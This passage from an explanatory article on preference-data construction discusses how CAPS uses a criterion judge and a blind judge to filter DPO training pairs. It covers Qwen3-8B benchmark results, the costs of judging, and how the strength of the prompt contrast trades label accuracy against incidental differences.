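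In one medical pair, a patient with high triglycerides worries about muscle side effects. The chosen response recommends omega-3 fatty acids, as the criterion requires, and the rejected one recommends fenofibrate. The first judge gives them 9 and 1 out of 10, while the blind judge gives them 8 and 6. The ratio is therefore 1, and the pair stays in the data even though the blind judge found the rejected response fairly good.

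A high ratio doesn't prove that the criterion caused the preference. Suppose one response cites its sources, is twice as long as the other, and leads by 6 points on the criterion and 3 on quality. The ratio is again 1, even if the blind judge rewarded only length. The test can reject a pair whose quality gap is much larger than its criterion gap, but it can't separate the effects of two features that occur together. Both judges are also the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different instructions, so they may share biases.

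Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on pairs chosen in four ways from the same pool of responses. IFBench tests how well a model follows instructions, and PLawBench tests practical legal work.

| Selection of pairs | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Blind judge only | 31.7 | 42.5 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.0 | 44.1 |
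| Both judges and both tests (CAPS) | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Using both judges worked best on each benchmark. But random pairs, whose labels carried no information from a judge, produced 4 of the 9.3 points gained on IFBench, so some of that improvement must come from something other than correct labels. The legal results are better evidence that labels matter, since random pairs lowered the score by almost 8 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

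CAPS also compared well with human-judged data. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0 on IFBench and 74.5 on a creative writing test when trained on 20,000 CAPS pairs, compared with 32.3 and 59.0 when trained on 35,000 human-judged pairs from the HelpSteer3 data set. In medicine, 2,000 CAPS pairs gave about the same HealthBench score as the human-judged data (45.3 compared with 45.2).

Generation-based labels are attractive mainly because they need no judge, and all this checking removes that advantage. The medical data took about 5.4 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, or nearly a dollar for each pair kept. Judging Tülu 3's data cost about four cents per request.

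### How far apart should the two processes be?

A wider gap between the processes makes the labels more accurate, but it usually increases the incidental differences too. Suppose a developer strengthens or weakens the prompts in the running example so that the weights on quality and on the marker change by the same factor.

| Strength of the contrast | Label error rate | Poor marked response's lead over good unmarked one |
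|---|---|---|
| Half | 35% | 1.17 points |
| As in the example | 22% | 2.33 points |
| Double | 8% | 4.66 points |

Doubling the contrast removes almost two thirds of the errors but also doubles the distortion. Halving the contrast reduces the distortion but leaves the order wrong. Correcting the order requires changing the ratio between the two weights, which matched prompts and minimal edits are meant to do.

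A wide gap also makes most pairs easy, so the reward model is trained on few fine distinctions. CAPS rejects requests where the criterion makes too little or too much difference, and pairs whose quality scores differ by less than 1 point or more than 5. The exact limits for requests hardly mattered on HealthBench, where several settings scored between 45.2 and 45.5, compared with 44.8 when requests were not filtered this way.

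Yang and colleagues suggest using weaker prompts for larger models. Larger models' responses probably vary less, so the same two phrases separate them further. They used the same prompts for their 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, which may have made the larger model's pairs easier to tell apart than necessary. If they had a judge that was reliable on close calls, they would deliberately bring the two responses closer together. Without such a judge, close pairs mostly add wrong labels, so a developer does better to keep a clear gap in quality and remove as many other differences as possible.
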